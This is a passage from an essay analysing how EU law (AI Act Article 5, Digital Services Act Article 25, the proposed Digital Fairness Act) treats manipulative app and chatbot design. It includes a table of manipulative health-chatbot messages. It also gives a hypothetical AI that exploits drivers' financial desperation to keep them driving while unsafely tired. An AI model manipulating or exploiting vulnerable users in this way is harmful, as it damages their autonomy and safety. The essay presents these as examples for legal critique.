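Susser and colleagues see the fundamental harm of manipulation as harm to a person's autonomy. The Act requires damage to decision-making and, separately, significant harm, for instance to someone's health or finances. How serious the manipulation must be depends on the setting. Marsfeldt and colleagues think that even minor manipulation may meet the threshold in finance, where the stakes are high.

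The mood-timed prompt is probably lawful under this article, even though it looked like a clear case of hidden influence, because an evening walk does not significantly harm most people. It could be unlawful if it predictably led to people getting hurt. A calorie counter that used hidden techniques to keep people with eating disorders logging their meals would be much more likely to break the law.

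Article 5(1)(b) does not require the first condition. An AI system can breach it openly if it exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This list of vulnerabilities is shorter than the philosophers' list. It leaves out feeling low for an evening, though severe depression might count as a disability. Poverty can count, which matters for the imagined version of Uber's log-off messages that tracked a driver's bills. If an AI system found drivers who were desperate for money and kept them on the road until they were too tired to drive safely, the regulator could point to a vulnerability and a likely harm, whether or not the drivers knew what the app was doing.

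### A table for designers

Marsfeldt and colleagues turn the ban into advice for people who build health chatbots. Their imagined chatbot helps stroke survivors at home, partly by encouraging them to exercise and take their medication. Design researchers made the first assessment, and four legal scholars then reviewed it over three rounds. The paper sets out six principles and illustrates each with an acceptable nudge and a manipulative version:

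| Principle | Acceptable nudge | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Asks whether the patient wants to do hand exercises now or later | Warns that recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
| Transparency | Explains that the exercises are due under the rehabilitation plan | Tells the patient to exercise and gives no reason |
| Truthfulness | Says that today's questionnaire will help to track recovery | Claims that 90% of similar patients never skip their exercises |
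| Proportionality | Says that medication supports recovery | Promises that medication will prevent another stroke |
| Care with vulnerabilities | Suggests a shorter session if the patient is tired | Says that skipping exercises means failing the family |
| Fit with the user's goals | Recalls the patient's own goal of a daily walk and offers to start | Says the patient should walk 10,000 steps a day |

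According to the table's heading, the manipulative versions lead to exclusion under the AI Act. The last pair is a good one to check because its manipulative version is nearly the same as the pre-set goal. The full message is, "You should be walking 10,000 steps a day, get going."

This is bossy and ignores what the patient wants, but it isn't subliminal, and it doesn't deceive anyone unless the chatbot implies that a doctor set the number. It also seems unlikely to appreciably impair an informed decision, since the patient can read it, disagree and stay in the chair. Significant harm is possible, because someone recovering from a stroke could be hurt trying to walk that far. But the harm would come from the bad medical advice, which would be just as dangerous in a polite tone. A chatbot for stroke survivors would probably count as a medical device, and the EU's rules on those are better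 suited to dealing with an unsafe target.

So the distinction between these two messages is not the legal one. The message about failing the family comes closer to being illegal, because many stroke survivors have lasting disabilities and depend on relatives, and Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require concealment. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited the disability and that serious harm was likely. Marsfeldt and colleagues include the harm threshold in their account of the law and warn readers not to treat the paper as a blueprint for compliance. The table is more useful as a guide to decent design than as a list of illegal practices.

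It could also give designers false confidence. "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" is the approved wording, but a company could send it when its model predicts that the patient is too low to refuse. That timing would violate the principle about vulnerabilities, and a designer who only compared the wording with the examples would miss it.

### Where ordinary apps fall between the laws

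Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule has no harm threshold, and it is much closer to the philosophers' concern with autonomy.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. An online platform is, roughly, a service that stores what users post and makes it public. Alice's social media feed qualifies, but a step counter that shows the woman her own total does not. It might qualify if it added a public feed where walkers posted their routes.

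Regulators can most easily win cases about plain deception. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because X sold the blue tick that marked an account as "verified" to anyone who paid, without properly checking who they were. The Commission could show that the tick was misleading without working out how it had affected any particular user's reasoning.

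The two laws together leave a large gap. Neither Article 5 nor Article 25 applies to a private step counter that uses hidden influence, as long as serious harm is not likely.

Older consumer law fills part of this gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it, notes that the directive applies to any trader targeting consumers in the EU. The false version of the streak warning, which tells the woman that her team needs her when it doesn't, looks like a misleading practice.

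This law protects only "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that lawyers now count a decision to continue using a service as transactional, and that the new proposal would write this into the law. A decision to walk around the block is harder to classify as transactional. The woman may therefore have a better case against a message that tricks her into opening the app than against one that tricks her into going out, even if she minds the second much more.

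### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026, but it isn't law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text entered into force.

Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, including makers of step counters. A design would only need to be *likely* to deceive or manipulate, so a regulator could judge the practice, as Susser and colleagues do, without proving its effect on a particular user. For some infringements across several countries, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

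Two other parts of the proposal are directly relevant to feedback apps. The first is a blacklist of ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would only have to show that the company used the design. The second is Article 17, on addictive features. It covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, some interactions with AI, and engagement streaks, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

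Article 17 would mostly require companies to let users switch features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks this leaves users to protect themselves, as cookie banners did. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't want the EU to act, so it is poor evidence of what users in general would choose.

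An off switch would still be worth having, though it would do little for someone like Sedaris. Domínguez de Olazábal also raises the worry that companies will cite the switch as a defence when the feature itself is manipulative. If a company uses the streak warning to lie about the team, the option to turn it off shouldn't excuse the lie.

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the category of addictive design. It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. This is a fair objection to the word "addictive". But someone who means to look at her feed for ten minutes and regularly stays for an hour has a problem even if she isn't ill, because her use is excessive by her own standard. A novel can also keep her up too late, but its publisher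 can't keep testing changes on her to find what holds her attention, as an app can.

Companies such as Apple, Google and TikTok object instead that existing law already deals with these harms (quoted in the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). They are partly right, since the 2005 directive is broad. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that deceptive designs are often illegal already, but says they have spread because proving unfairness takes a complicated legal assessment. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Losses of this size would rarely count as significant harm to any individual under the AI Act, but they are worth preventing if the estimate is roughly right.

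The proposal is less helpful with the mood-timed prompt. It would recognise that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or disability, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. But the wording refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and an ordinary bad evening may not be grave enough. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the impact assessment also favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include one. So the woman would probably have to rely on the general ban in Article 10, and a court would have to decide whether the timing of the prompt was manipulative.

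### How exact does the definition have to be?

Cass Sunstein's 2025 proposal for a right against manipulation faces the same problem on a larger scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies the right to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", meaning deliberate efforts to make an action harder than it needs to be. An app that buries its step-goal setting three menus deep is a small example.

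Sunstein thinks an approximate definition of manipulation is good enough for this purpose. His earlier work on manipulation as a kind of theft suggests why. He worried that a general legal right not to be manipulated would be vague and too broad, so he proposed starting with bans on particular practices. Legislators can then use a rough idea of manipulation to decide which practices to ban, while companies and courts only have to apply the bans. They can check, for example, whether cancelling a subscription takes more steps than starting one, without having to define manipulation.

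A list covers only tricks that somebody has already noticed, and the optimiser can find new ones every month. Under its proposal, the Commission could add designs to the blacklist without a new law, but the list would always be some way behind the software. A general ban is needed as well, and for that a rough definition is sometimes enough. The false streak warning is deceptive on any ordinary understanding of the word, so a court could condemn it without choosing between theories. Under the hidden-influence account, the cartoon badge version is not manipulative, but under the trickery account it may be, so a company that sends it could not know in advance whether it was breaking the law.
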